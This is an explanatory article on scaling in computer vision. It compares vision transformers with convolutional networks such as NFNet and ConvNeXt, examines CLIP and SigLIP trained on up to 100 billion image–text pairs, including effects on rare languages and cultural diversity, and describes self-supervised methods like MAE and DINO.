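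In a second experiment, Wickrema and colleagues kept the data and training length fixed and varied the model's size from 86 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The loss barely changed. They took this as a sign that satellite models are limited by data rather than parameters, but acknowledged that the larger models may have been undertrained because they saw less data per parameter.

The JFT results make undertraining a less convincing explanation. In that study, larger models did better after the same number of images, even in very short runs. After 20,000 steps on the three-billion-image dataset, Ti/16 scored 23.6% in the 10-shot test, B/16 45.7% and L/16 49.7%. But the two studies measured different things. Filling in missing pixels may be about equally hard for all these models even if the larger ones learn features that are more useful for finding ships or roads. Wickrema and colleagues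 left tests on such tasks for future work.

The experiments don't establish a shortage of data, though one is still possible. If data were the bottleneck, more images should lower the loss noticeably, but in the three successful runs they lowered it only slightly. The JFT study could distinguish between bottlenecks because it varied model size, dataset size and training length together. L/16 was clearly short of data because its results on 30 million and 3 billion images were the same early in training and then diverged. Ti/16's results on the two datasets never diverged.

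## Convolutional networks trained at the same scale

Zhai and colleagues showed how much vision transformers gain from billions of images, but they didn't train convolutional networks on the same images. Two years later, Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind did. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), they reported that purely convolutional networks reached about the same ImageNet accuracy as vision transformers with about the same training time. This result is the strongest challenge to the idea that transformers scale better than convolutional networks on images.

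### NFNets on four billion images

The networks are NFNets, a family of ResNets introduced in 2021 that omit the normalisation layers usually used to keep training stable. Smith and colleagues did not change the architecture and tuned only simple settings, such as the learning rate. They pretrained networks of increasing depth and width on JFT-4B for between a quarter of an epoch and eight epochs, using 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips.

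The loss on 130,000 held-out JFT images fell as a power law in compute. It did not level off as the ResNets had in the 2020 subset runs, although those runs varied data, not compute. Increasing model size and training length at about the same rate worked best, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found for language models. Above roughly 5,000 core-hours, going through the four billion images more than once improved results.

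The network trained with the most compute, NFNet-F7+, ran for eight epochs, or about 32 billion image presentations. It scored 90.3% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, and 90.4% when fine-tuning included repeated augmentation.

| Model | Type | Pretraining data | TPU-v4 core-hours | ImageNet (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | JFT-4B | 110,000 | 90.3–90.4 |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | JFT-3B | 120,000 | 90.2 |
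| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | JFT-3B | 130,000 | 90.3 |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | JFT-3B | 280,000 | 90.45 |

The transformers had been trained on older chips, so Smith and colleagues estimated their TPU-v4 training times from the speed of the original code on the newer hardware. Lucas Beyer, one of the original vision transformer researchers, helped with the estimate. Smith and colleagues concluded that there is "no strong evidence" that pretrained vision transformers beat pretrained convolutional networks in a fair comparison.

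### How precise the match is

The compute figures are rough. Smith and colleagues estimated the NFNets' training time by eye, from the typical number of steps per second when nothing interrupted a run. The table also gives hours on one kind of chip, not arithmetic operations. The researchers had optimised NFNets for that chip, and they do less well on other hardware, where the transformers might take less time to train.

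JFT-4B is also about a third larger than JFT-3B. ViT-L/16 gained half a point when Zhai and colleagues went from one to three billion images. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of dataset size, a further third would add only about 0.1 points, but the differences in the table are also tiny.

The main weakness of this comparison is that ImageNet is so close to saturation that a large difference in efficiency would barely affect the scores. The law that Zhai and colleagues fitted to fine-tuned transformers predicts an error of about 10.1% at ViT-g/14's budget, 10.4% at half that budget and 10.8% at a quarter. So if convolutional networks needed twice the compute of transformers, they would score only about 0.3 points lower for the same budget, and differences in data and fine-tuning could hide that gap. If they needed four times the compute, the gap would be about 0.7 points, which would be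 harder to miss. The NFNet result is therefore good evidence against the upper end of the two- to fourfold advantage that Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported over ResNets, and weak evidence against the lower end.

Harder tests such as ObjectNet might also show a difference between the models. ViT-G/14's lead over BiT-L was much larger on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. However, Smith and colleagues reported accuracy only on ImageNet.

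### Two claims about scale

Smith and colleagues wrote that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods that exploit growing compute eventually outperform others. People often cite the vision transformer as support for the same lesson. Both results can be cited this way because the lesson tends to combine two different claims.

Suppose the error of each architecture follows a simplified version of the law that Zhai and colleagues fitted, $E = aC^{-b} + c$, where $C$ is compute. The claim that scale matters more than architecture then means that a large change in $C$ affects the error much more than changing the architecture at the same $C$. The separate claim that transformers make better use of scale means that they have a larger exponent $b$ or a lower floor $c$, so their advantage grows with compute. A transformer that always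 needs half as much compute as a convolutional network to reach the same error has a smaller $a$ but the same $b$ and $c$. It is more efficient, but it does not scale better in this sense.

The NFNet result supports the claim that scale matters more than architecture. The best NFNet without extra data had scored 86.8%, so large-scale pretraining added 3.6 points, while the convolutional network and the transformers with similar budgets differ by at most 0.2 points. But Smith and colleagues limited their conclusion to "sensibly designed" models, meaning ones that are expressive enough and train stably. That condition is demanding, since NFNets are themselves the product of years of design.

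The result is much less informative about whether transformers make better use of scale. Smith and colleagues had a curve for NFNets but compared it with only three published transformers, all near the top of the compute range. Two models can perform equally well at one level of compute and differ at a higher one. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, a training method called CLIP outperformed another, MaMMUT, at low compute but did worse beyond a threshold of $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$ operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that in language, the transformer's advantage over an older architecture, the LSTM, grows with scale. For images, whether transformers benefit more from scale depends on which convolutional network they are compared with.

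### ConvNeXt and the modern recipe

The ResNets in the 2020 comparison used a 2015 design. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) changed a ResNet-50 step by step until it resembled a transformer in everything except attention. They modeled it on Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows and lowers the image's resolution in stages, as convolutional networks do. They kept the number of operations roughly constant and trained every version on ImageNet alone.

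| Cumulative change | ImageNet (%) |
| --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 with its original training | 76.1 |
| 300 epochs with a transformer's training recipe | 78.8 |
| Different number of blocks in each stage | 79.4 |
| Image cut into 4 × 4 patches at the start | 79.5 |
| Separate spatial filters for each channel, wider network | 80.5 |
| Wider middle layer in each block | 80.6 |
| Spatial filters moved earlier and enlarged to 7 × 7 | 80.6 |
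| Fewer nonlinear functions | 81.3 |
| Fewer normalisation layers, of a different type | 81.5 |
| Separate layers for lowering the resolution | 82.0 |
| Swin-T, for comparison | 81.3 |

The training recipe, which resembles DeiT's, accounts for 2.7 points of the improvement, and the design changes account for 3.2. The finished network, ConvNeXt, has no attention. Liu and colleagues pointed out that other researchers had already studied each of the design changes separately.

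ConvNeXt's lead of 0.7 points over Swin is weak evidence that convolution is better, because Liu and colleagues selected their changes by ImageNet accuracy and gave Swin no comparable search. It is much better evidence that the ResNet did not need attention to catch up. They also built versions of ConvNeXt that keep the same resolution at every depth, as a vision transformer does, and have about the same number of parameters and operations as one. The small, base and large versions scored 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6%, against 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6% for vision transformers with improved training.

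The result held with ten times as many images. After 90 epochs of pretraining on ImageNet-21k, ConvNeXt-L scored 87.5%, compared with 87.3% for a Swin of the same size and 86.8% for ViT-L/16. The older ResNet152x4 had scored 85.4% after pretraining on the same dataset, though it performs about eight times as many operations per image as ConvNeXt-L. On this dataset, improving the convolutional design raised accuracy by more than the gap between the old ResNet and either transformer. ConvNeXt also matched or beat Swin at locating objects, a task that had been difficult for plain vision transformers.

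These results make the 2020 comparison weaker evidence about convolution. Architecture still mattered, since redesigning the network at constant compute raised accuracy by more than three points.

### A network without convolution or attention

MLP-Mixer tests the same question from the opposite direction. Tolstikhin and colleagues arranged the patches of an image in a table $X$, with one row per patch and one column per channel. In each layer, a small two-layer network first processes every column, which moves information between patches:

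$$U_{*,i} = X_{*,i} + W_2\,\sigma(W_1\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X)_{*,i}).$$

Here $X_{*,i}$ is column $i$, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold learned weights. A second small network then processes every row, combining the channels within a patch. Tolstikhin and colleagues acknowledged that one can describe Mixer as a very unusual convolutional network with filters as large as the image. But it lacks the small local filters that give convolution its bias.

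The largest Mixer pretrained on JFT-300M reached 87.94% on ImageNet, 0.6 points below ViT-H/14, and used less than half the training compute. Mixer did much worse with less data. When pretrained on ImageNet alone, the L/16 version of Mixer scored 71.8% and the L/16 vision transformer scored 76.1%. The gap shrank from 4.4 points to 1.6 with ImageNet-21k and 0.8 with JFT-300M.

Three quite different ways of combining information across an image therefore give similar accuracy when data is plentiful, which supports the claim that scale matters more than architecture.

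### Both architectures under one recipe

To find out which architecture makes better use of scale, researchers have to train both in the same way at several sizes. Chen, Yu and colleagues did this in *ViTamin* (2024) with CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar outputs. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. In this test, the model picks the category whose written name best matches the image, without training on ImageNet's labels.

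| Models | 128 million images seen | 512 million | 1.28 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S/16 | 38.4 | 53.8 | 59.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.0 | 53.3 | 59.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 45.8 | 60.0 | 65.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 41.4 | 59.4 | 65.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | 49.4 | 66.4 | 71.9 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 42.8 | 63.0 | 70.2 |

The transformer gained more from model size. With 1.28 billion images, going from the base to the large model added 6.3 points for the transformer and 4.9 for ConvNeXt, even though ConvNeXt-XL performs a third more operations per image than ViT-L/16. But ConvNeXt gained more from longer training on more images, which cut the transformer's lead among the large models from 6.6 points to 3.4 and then 1.7. The 2020 result would suggest that the lead would grow, but its decline fits the near-tie between NFNets and transformers after billions of images.

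Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the number of distinct images. They trained the small models on 14.2 million images for 90 epochs, again making 1.28 billion training examples, counting repeats. ViT-S/16 scored 45.7% and ConvNeXt-T scored 45.9%. Both scored about 14 points higher when trained on 1.28 billion distinct images. For this pair, the transformer depended no more on a large dataset than the convolutional network did, and it gained no more from new data.

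Chen and colleagues concluded that vision transformers scale best and that pure convolutional networks have limited capacity when data is abundant. Their results support this for model size, but not for data. Part of the transformers' lead may also come from their finer feature grids rather than from attention. ConvNeXt ends with a coarser grid than a transformer with 16-pixel patches, and it beat similarly sized transformers with 32-pixel patches. Hybrids, which use convolutions in the early layers and attention in the later ones, generally did better than either. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports 90.88% accuracy on ImageNet for a hybrid pretrained on JFT-3B. This is higher than any model in the NFNet comparison.

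The crossover from 2020 reappears when the convolutional network is an old one. In *Scaling (Down) CLIP* (2024), ResNet-50 did better than ViT-B/32 when trained on few image–text pairs and worse when trained on more than 400 million. Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared nearly the same two networks on a different training task, so the original observation was sound, but it doesn't extend to every convolutional network.

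### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly find small differences between convolutional networks and vision transformers when training is similar. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compared how well networks trained only on ImageNet recognised objects from fragments of their outlines. Convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and vision transformers 31.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

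Medical imaging provides a larger comparison, with a clearer division between tasks. For *nnFoundation*, independent teams tuned several pretraining methods on 630,000 three-dimensional scans, with a limit of 400 GPU-hours per method. The convolutional network did best at outlining and locating structures, and the transformer at classifying whole scans. The final models, trained on 2.1 million scans, showed the same pattern across dozens of datasets.

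However, the two networks no longer had equal budgets. The convolutional network took about 500 GPU-hours to pretrain and the transformer about 12,500. This makes the convolutional network's lead at outlining structures more impressive. It also makes the transformer's lead at classification hard to attribute to architecture. The training task is a further complication, because both networks learned by filling in hidden parts of scans, and this pretraining left the convolutional network worse at classification than training from scratch.

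The pretraining method can matter more than the architecture. *DINOv3* (2025) describes ConvNeXts trained to imitate a transformer with seven billion parameters. The largest scored 47.8 at labelling every pixel of a scene, while the same architecture scored 33.3 after ordinary supervised training. In *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026), a similar change of pretraining raised a ConvNeXt's score on outdoor scenes from 68.6% to 70.4%. A comparison of an off-the-shelf convolutional network and an off-the-shelf transformer may therefore mainly measure differences in pretraining.

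### Practical reasons to use transformers

Vision transformers are now the standard image encoders in leading vision models and in language models that accept images, according to *Self-supervised pretraining for an iterative image size agnostic vision transformer* (2026). Better scaling is only one possible reason. Another is that transformers take a sequence of vectors, which can come from text, image patches or video frames, so a laboratory can use much the same components, software and expertise for all of them. Smith and colleagues acknowledged this advantage.

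Transformers can also skip parts of an image. If researchers remove three quarters of the patches, the transformer processes a shorter sequence, and each attention head computes about a sixteenth as many weights. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) sped up training this way by a factor of 2.8 or more, in a task where the model reconstructs the missing patches. *Scaling Language-Image Pre-training via Masking* (2022) applied the same idea to images with captions and cut the computation for processing each image to a quarter.

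A convolution operates on a complete grid, so ordinary software still processes the masked patches of an image. *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023) found that masking could speed up ConvNeXt only modestly for this reason. But ConvNeXt-B could train on images shrunk to 96 by 96 pixels and lose no more than 1.5 points, so convolutional networks can make a similar saving without masking.

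At high resolution, convolutional networks can have the practical advantage, because the computation needed for full attention grows with the square of the number of patches. *ConvLLaVA* (2024) compared a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer as image encoders for a language model, with each passing it 576 vectors per image. The ConvNeXt compressed its input more, so it could take images 768 pixels wide, compared with 336 for the transformer. On general questions about pictures, the two scored almost the same, at 68.5% and 68.1%. On questions about scanned documents, where small print matters, the ConvNeXt scored 51.6% and the transformer 29.2%.

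## Training on one hundred billion image–text pairs

JFT-4B, the largest labelled collection in the experiments so far, has about four billion images. The web has many more images that come with some text. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind trained vision transformers on 100 billion such image–text pairs, ten times the largest dataset reported until then. They found almost no gain over ten billion pairs on the usual tests, but a clear gain on rare languages.

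### Captions instead of labels

An ordinary classifier can name only the categories on its fixed list, and adding one means collecting labelled examples and training again. Captions already written for web pages can mention anything people write about. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image–text pairs by searching for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, keeping at most 20,000 pairs for each.

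OpenAI first trained a network to predict each image's caption word by word. The network learned slowly because very different texts can accompany the same image. Predicting which words appeared, in any order, made training three times as fast. Predicting only which caption belonged to which image, the method used in CLIP, made it another four times as fast.

Each training step uses a batch of $N$ pairs. An image encoder, such as a vision transformer, turns each image into a vector, and a text encoder turns each caption into a vector of the same length. The program scales the vectors to length 1 and computes the similarity $x_i \cdot y_j$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$. Of these $N^2$ combinations, $N$ are real pairs and the rest are mismatches. Training of this kind, called contrastive, adjusts both encoders so that real pairs become more similar and mismatches less similar.

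For zero-shot classification, researchers compare the image vector with the vector of a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a beagle", so they only need to write new texts to use a new list of categories. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, which had trained on all of ImageNet's training images, without using any of those images.

### The sigmoid loss

CLIP's loss for image $i$ is

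$$-\log \frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}},$$

where $t$ is a learned constant that stretches the similarities. The loss is low when the right caption scores far above every other caption in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption over all the images.

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced this multiple choice with a separate yes-or-no decision for every combination. Their method, SigLIP, estimates the probability that caption $j$ belongs to image $i$ as $\sigma(t\,x_i\cdot y_j + b)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $b$ is another learned constant. The loss is

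$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_j \log \sigma\big(z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j + b)\big),$$

with $z_{ij} = 1$ for real pairs and $-1$ for mismatches.

The constant $b$ is there because mismatches vastly outnumber real pairs. A batch of 32,768 pairs produces more than a billion combinations, and only one in 32,768 is real. Training starts with $t = 10$ and $b = -10$, so a combination with a similarity of zero starts with a probability of being real of $\sigma(-10)$, or about one in 22,000, which is close to the true share. Without $b$, that probability would start at one half, and the first updates would mostly correct it.

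Each term of the sigmoid loss depends on only one image and one caption, so the chips can process the combinations in pieces and need less memory. On four TPUv4 chips, SigLIP could use batches of 4,096 pairs, while CLIP could use only 2,048. SigLIP was clearly more accurate with batches below about 16,000, but the difference nearly vanished with larger ones. Both losses assume that a caption matches only its own image, which is slightly false, since two beagle photographs in the same batch could often swap captions.

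### One, ten and one hundred billion pairs

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) used SigLIP to measure the value of more distinct pairs. Their dataset, WebLI-100B, combines images from the web with their page titles and the alternative text that web authors supply. They removed harmful images, personal information and copies of test images, but did not filter by language or quality. They also drew random subsets of one and ten billion pairs.

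They trained three sizes of vision transformer (ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14). Every full run processed 100 billion examples, or 100 passes over the smallest dataset, ten over the middle one and one over the largest. Runs of the same model size therefore used equal compute and differed only in the number of distinct pairs. The table shows ViT-H's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, during training.

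| Distinct pairs | 3 billion examples | 10 billion | 33 billion | 100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 64.3 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| 10 billion | 65.5 | 70.4 | 73.0 | 74.4 |
| 100 billion | 66.0 | 70.5 | 73.4 | 75.1 |

Heavy repetition hurt performance. With one billion pairs, accuracy peaked at 71.0% after 33 passes and then fell by 0.6 points, while the other two runs kept improving. A drop that small in one run could be chance, but all three model sizes also did worse after 100 passes over the billion pairs than after 33 on COCO, a test of matching photographs to captions. Ten passes over ten billion pairs did much less harm, and those runs finished 0.4 to 1.2 points behind the runs without repeats on ImageNet.

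Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no statistically significant difference across all the standard tests ($p = 0.9$). Gains on some tests nearly balanced losses on others. For instance, ViT-H improved from 60.9% to 63.7% at telling bird species apart but fell from 94.0% to 91.1% on Caltech 101, an older collection of everyday objects. The extra data may still have had some effect, since ImageNet accuracy rose for all three model sizes, but a gain of about one point is small for 90 billion more pairs.

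The extra data also made little difference to how well vision transformers worked as image encoders in larger systems. Wang and colleagues connected their ViT-L encoders to PaliGemma, a Google model that describes images and answers questions about them. In one setup, the average score was 75.1 with the encoder trained on one billion pairs, 73.7 with ten billion and 75.3 with 100 billion. A second setup showed the same pattern.

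### Why rare concepts need so much data

Suppose a concept, such as a regional festival, appears once in every ten million pairs. On average, a random sample of one billion pairs then contains 100 examples of it, a sample of ten billion contains 1,000, and a sample of 100 billion contains 10,000. In an experiment like Wang's, every full run would show the model this festival about 10,000 times. With the smallest dataset, the run would use the same 100 pictures 100 times each, and with the largest it would use 10,000 different pictures.

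A concept that appears once in 10,000 pairs already has 100,000 examples in the smallest dataset. To see how this affects test scores, suppose that accuracy on any concept is 30% with 100 distinct examples, rises by 20 points with each tenfold increase, and stops at 90%. These numbers are invented, but they give the following accuracies:

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
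| Common concept | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Rare concept | 30.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 99% common, 1% rare | 89.4% | 89.6% | 89.8% |

The two tests give different but accurate results for the same model. Accuracy on the rare concept more than doubles with more data, but someone who looked only at the mixed test would conclude that returns to data had ended.

In real models, accuracy depends on frequency in roughly this way. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five image–text datasets. They counted a pair only if the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. Accuracy rose by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in frequency, even after they removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test images. More than two thirds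 of the concepts were extremely rare, and these were mostly the same in every dataset, so a larger web crawl is unlikely to change the mix much.

They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 models they tried scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Rarity may not fully explain the lower scores, because some of these concepts are probably hard to tell apart however many pictures a model has seen. The frequency counts compare different concepts within one dataset, so they don't directly show what happens to a single concept as the dataset grows.

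### Rare languages

The results for Telugu, an Indian language found on 0.036% of the pages in WebLI-100B, are more direct evidence. If Telugu's share of pairs is the same as its share of pages, the three datasets contain about 360,000, 3.6 million and 36 million Telugu pairs. Wang and colleagues had the model find the Telugu caption that matched a photograph among the captions for 3,600 photographs. The table shows ViT-H's accuracy in per cent.

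| Distinct pairs | 3 billion examples | 10 billion | 33 billion | 100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 billion | 7.9 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 26.9 |
| 100 billion | 7.5 | 17.5 | 27.4 | 34.7 |

As expected, the lower two runs were nearly equal at first, because neither repeated any pairs during the first ten billion examples. They separated clearly only after the ten-billion dataset began to repeat. ViT-B and ViT-L showed the same pattern, so this is good evidence that distinct examples caused the gain.

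Repetition helped more when there were more Telugu pairs to repeat. Ten passes over 3.6 million pairs raised accuracy from 16.2% to 26.9%. With 360,000 pairs, a hundred passes gave no better accuracy than the first three.

Increasing the dataset from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs raised ViT-H's average accuracy by 2.8 points across seven rare languages, compared with 1.3 points for more common languages. Some languages were too rare for even the largest dataset to help. Accuracy for Maori, which appears on 0.001% of pages, stayed at about 1%.

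### Guessing where a photograph comes from

The other large gain was on a test from *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024), designed to measure how much an image encoder has learned about different parts of the world. A linear classifier, trained on the encoder's output for a few photographs from each place, predicts where other photographs were taken. One version uses Dollar Street, a collection of pictures of household items from 63 countries. With ten photographs per country, ViT-L's accuracy rose from 35.9% after pretraining on ten billion pairs to 41.7% after pretraining on 100 billion. Wang and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement across all their tests of cultural diversity ($p = 0.002$).

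This result is harder to interpret than the one for Telugu, because the two runs differed from the start. After three billion examples, when neither run should have repeated anything, the 100-billion run was already ahead by 2.4 points for ViT-L and 5.8 points for ViT-H. A larger supply of distinct pairs can't explain a lead at that stage. Chance probably doesn't explain it either, because when Pouget and colleagues trained similar models three times with different random seeds, the uncertainty on this test was about 0.6 points or less. The subsets may have differed in some unintended way. ViT-L's lead did grow to 5.8 points by the end, as one would expect if distinct examples helped, but ViT-H's shrank slightly to 5.4.

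Identifying a photograph's country is also a different task from recognising the objects in it. On naming objects in the Dollar Street photographs, the extra 90 billion pairs raised ViT-H's score by 1.2 points and lowered ViT-L's by 0.9. ViT-H still scored far higher on objects from the richest homes than on those from the poorest, though the gap narrowed slightly, from 33.0 points to 32.1. The evidence for a broad cultural benefit is therefore weaker than the significance test suggests.

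### Filtering and rebalancing

Developers usually filter web data before training. Many keep only pairs with English text, which improves results on ImageNet but worsens them elsewhere. Pouget and colleagues compared a model trained on English pairs with one trained on worldwide pairs whose captions they had translated into English. The English model scored higher on ImageNet (70.4% versus 68.2%) but lower on landmarks from 84 countries (43.8% versus 49.5%). It labeled Iran's Milad Tower as Canada's CN Tower. Training on worldwide pairs and switching to English pairs for the last sixth of the run gave 70.3% on ImageNet and 45.9% on landmarks, so changing the order of the data could reduce this tradeoff.

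Another common filter keeps the pairs that an existing CLIP model rates as well matched. Wang and colleagues trained ViT-L on five billion English pairs chosen at random and on five billion chosen by CLIP. The filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 75.7% to 76.1% but lowered accuracy at identifying the country where a Dollar Street photograph was taken from 27.5% to 17.2%. A filter probably gives low ratings to pictures of things that were rare in its own training data. CLIP's mostly English training can't be the whole reason, because a second filter, trained on multilingual data, lowered the score to 12.2%. That second filter slightly improved accuracy at naming objects in the same photographs, so filtering doesn't lower accuracy on every test of cultural diversity.

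When some concepts are too rare in the training data, developers can also increase their share of the examples. Wang and colleagues raised each of the seven rare languages to 1% of the examples. With ten billion pairs, this increased ViT-L's average accuracy on those languages from 22.9% to 28.0%. Using 100 billion pairs without rebalancing gave only 25.0%, so rebalancing helped these languages more than using ten times as much data, though it lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 points. But developers have to know in advance what to rebalance, and repeating the same examples limits the benefit. Even when Maori's share of the full dataset was increased a thousandfold, the model found the right photograph for a Maori caption only 3.8% of the time.

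### Comparing training methods over whole curves

The crossover between CLIP and MaMMUT mentioned earlier comes from *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, published in June 2025. MaMMUT adds a second task to CLIP's, writing the caption. The researchers trained both methods on public datasets. They combined 15 model configurations with up to 11 training lengths, from 1.28 million to three billion examples, and fitted a curve with an error floor to the best results at each level of compute. Their constants for DataComp, a public dataset of 1.4 billion pairs, give these zero-shot error rates on ImageNet:

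| Operations | CLIP | MaMMUT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10^{18}$ | 64% | 72% |
| $10^{19}$ | 42% | 45% |
| $10^{20}$ | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| $10^{21}$ | 22% | 20% |

A laboratory that compared the methods only at $10^{18}$ operations would reject the one that does better at $10^{21}$. The crossover came at a similar point on two other datasets and when finding images from their captions. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to label every pixel, the crossover came much earlier, at about $10^{18}$ operations.

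The researchers also trained SigLIP on DataComp and found it scaled no better than CLIP. This fits the earlier finding that the two losses perform almost equally with large batches. The strong results of Google's released SigLIP models may therefore come more from Google's private data than from the sigmoid loss. Dataset rankings also depended on the test. Training on DataComp led to better classification than training on Re-LAION, another public collection, but not to better image search.

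The curves also give a rough estimate of how much repetition lowers accuracy. They predicted 82.0% accuracy for a large MaMMUT model trained on 12.8 billion distinct pairs. The actual model was trained on about nine passes over 1.4 billion pairs and reached 80.3%, and the researchers attributed the shortfall to repetition. However, a CLIP model with the same amount of repetition fell only 0.4 points short of its prediction, so part of MaMMUT's shortfall may be forecasting error.

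Extrapolating far beyond the measurements is riskier still. In the main fit, MaMMUT's error floor is 7.6% and CLIP's is 11.1%. When the researchers used a constant learning rate, the crossover stayed in about the same place, but MaMMUT's floor rose to 19.8% and CLIP's to 12.1%. Those two curves would cross again at around $10^{22}$ operations, with CLIP ahead beyond that point. There is good evidence that MaMMUT is better at $10^{21}$ operations, but the two fits give different predictions about which method would win with ten or a hundred times more compute.

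## Learning from billions of images without labels

Self-supervised learning takes its training task from the image itself, rather than from labels like JFT's or captions like CLIP's, so any photograph can be used. "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words", the 2020 paper that introduced the vision transformer, reported a first attempt at this. Half of the patches in each JFT image were corrupted, mostly by hiding them, and ViT-B/16 was trained to predict each corrupted patch's average colour from a list of 512 colours. After fine-tuning, the model scored 79.9% on ImageNet, two points more than training from scratch but about four points less than pretraining on JFT's labels.

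Most of the benefit came in the first tenth of the training. Pretraining on ImageNet's own images helped about as much as pretraining on JFT, so although the method could use any image, it gained little from JFT's 300 million. By 2025, image-only models had come within a percentage point of the best caption-trained models on ImageNet. The image-only models used harder training tasks and much larger networks, and their developers chose the images far more carefully.

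### Filling in patches or matching a teacher

One family of methods still predicts what is missing. A masked autoencoder (MAE) typically hides 75% of the patches, and a small network called the decoder reconstructs their pixels from the encoder's output for the rest. If $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ the true pixels of patch $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ the prediction, the loss is the average squared error

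$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2.$$

Neighbouring patches look so alike that a network can often fill in a hidden patch well by copying colours from the patches around it. Yang, Li and colleagues made copying harder by hiding blocks of 2 × 2 patches instead of single ones (*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, 2025). This raised ImageNet accuracy by 19 points in a nearest-neighbour test, which gives each image the most common label among the training images with the most similar network outputs.

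The other family, which includes DINOv2 and DINOv3, trains a network to give matching outputs for different views of the same image. The program cuts several crops from a photograph and alters their colours. One network, the teacher, processes the large crops, and another, the student, processes both large and small ones. Each network sorts each crop into thousands of nameless categories that form during training. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) gives the loss as

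$$L = -\sum_{u}\sum_{v \neq u} q(u)^{\top} \log p(v),$$

where $q(u)$ holds the teacher's probabilities for view $u$ and $p(v)$ the student's for view $v$. Suppose there are three categories and the teacher gives them 80%, 15% and 5%. A student that answers 60%, 30% and 10% for another crop has a loss of 0.70, and one that answers 20%, 30% and 50% has a loss of 1.50.

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights, so the teacher needs no training of its own. Both networks could reach a perfect score by putting every image in the same category. To prevent this, the method spreads the teacher's outputs evenly over the categories. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also hide patches from the student and train it to predict the teacher's output for them.

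Matching crops relies on the same kind of assumption as DeiT's augmentation. Predicting pixels assumes less, but it makes the network use capacity to model lighting and texture, which matter little for naming objects but more for judging depth.

### Image-only and image–text models on the same data

Earlier comparisons between CLIP and image-only models such as DINOv2 couldn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because CLIP usually trained on billions of web images and DINOv2 on 142 million selected ones. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) used both methods to train models on the same two billion web images, giving the captions only to CLIP. They then froze each encoder, connected it to the same language model and trained the combination to answer questions about images. The table shows average scores over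 16 question-answering tests.

| Encoder training | 1 billion parameters | 2 billion | 3 billion | 5 billion | 7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web images, DINOv2 method | 49.0 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 53.9 |
| Web images, MAE | 49.2 | 50.6 | 50.9 | 51.5 | – |
| Web images with captions, CLIP | 52.3 | 53.0 | 53.2 | 52.5 | 53.0 |
| ImageNet only, DINOv2 method | 46.4 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 46.3 | – |

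The image-only models kept improving with size, while CLIP levelled off after three billion parameters. Their steady rise over five sizes is unlikely to be chance. Their final lead of 0.9 points is less certain, since CLIP's own scores vary by about that much from one size to the next.

CLIP plateaued when trained on two billion pairs, but that was not its limit on these questions. A released CLIP model with about two billion parameters, trained on 12.8 billion examples, scored 54.8 in the same evaluation, higher than any CLIP model in the table. The results in the table are better evidence that the image-only method gains more from a very large network at the two-billion training length. At seven billion parameters, the image-only method beat CLIP at every training length Fan and colleagues tried, from one to eight billion images.

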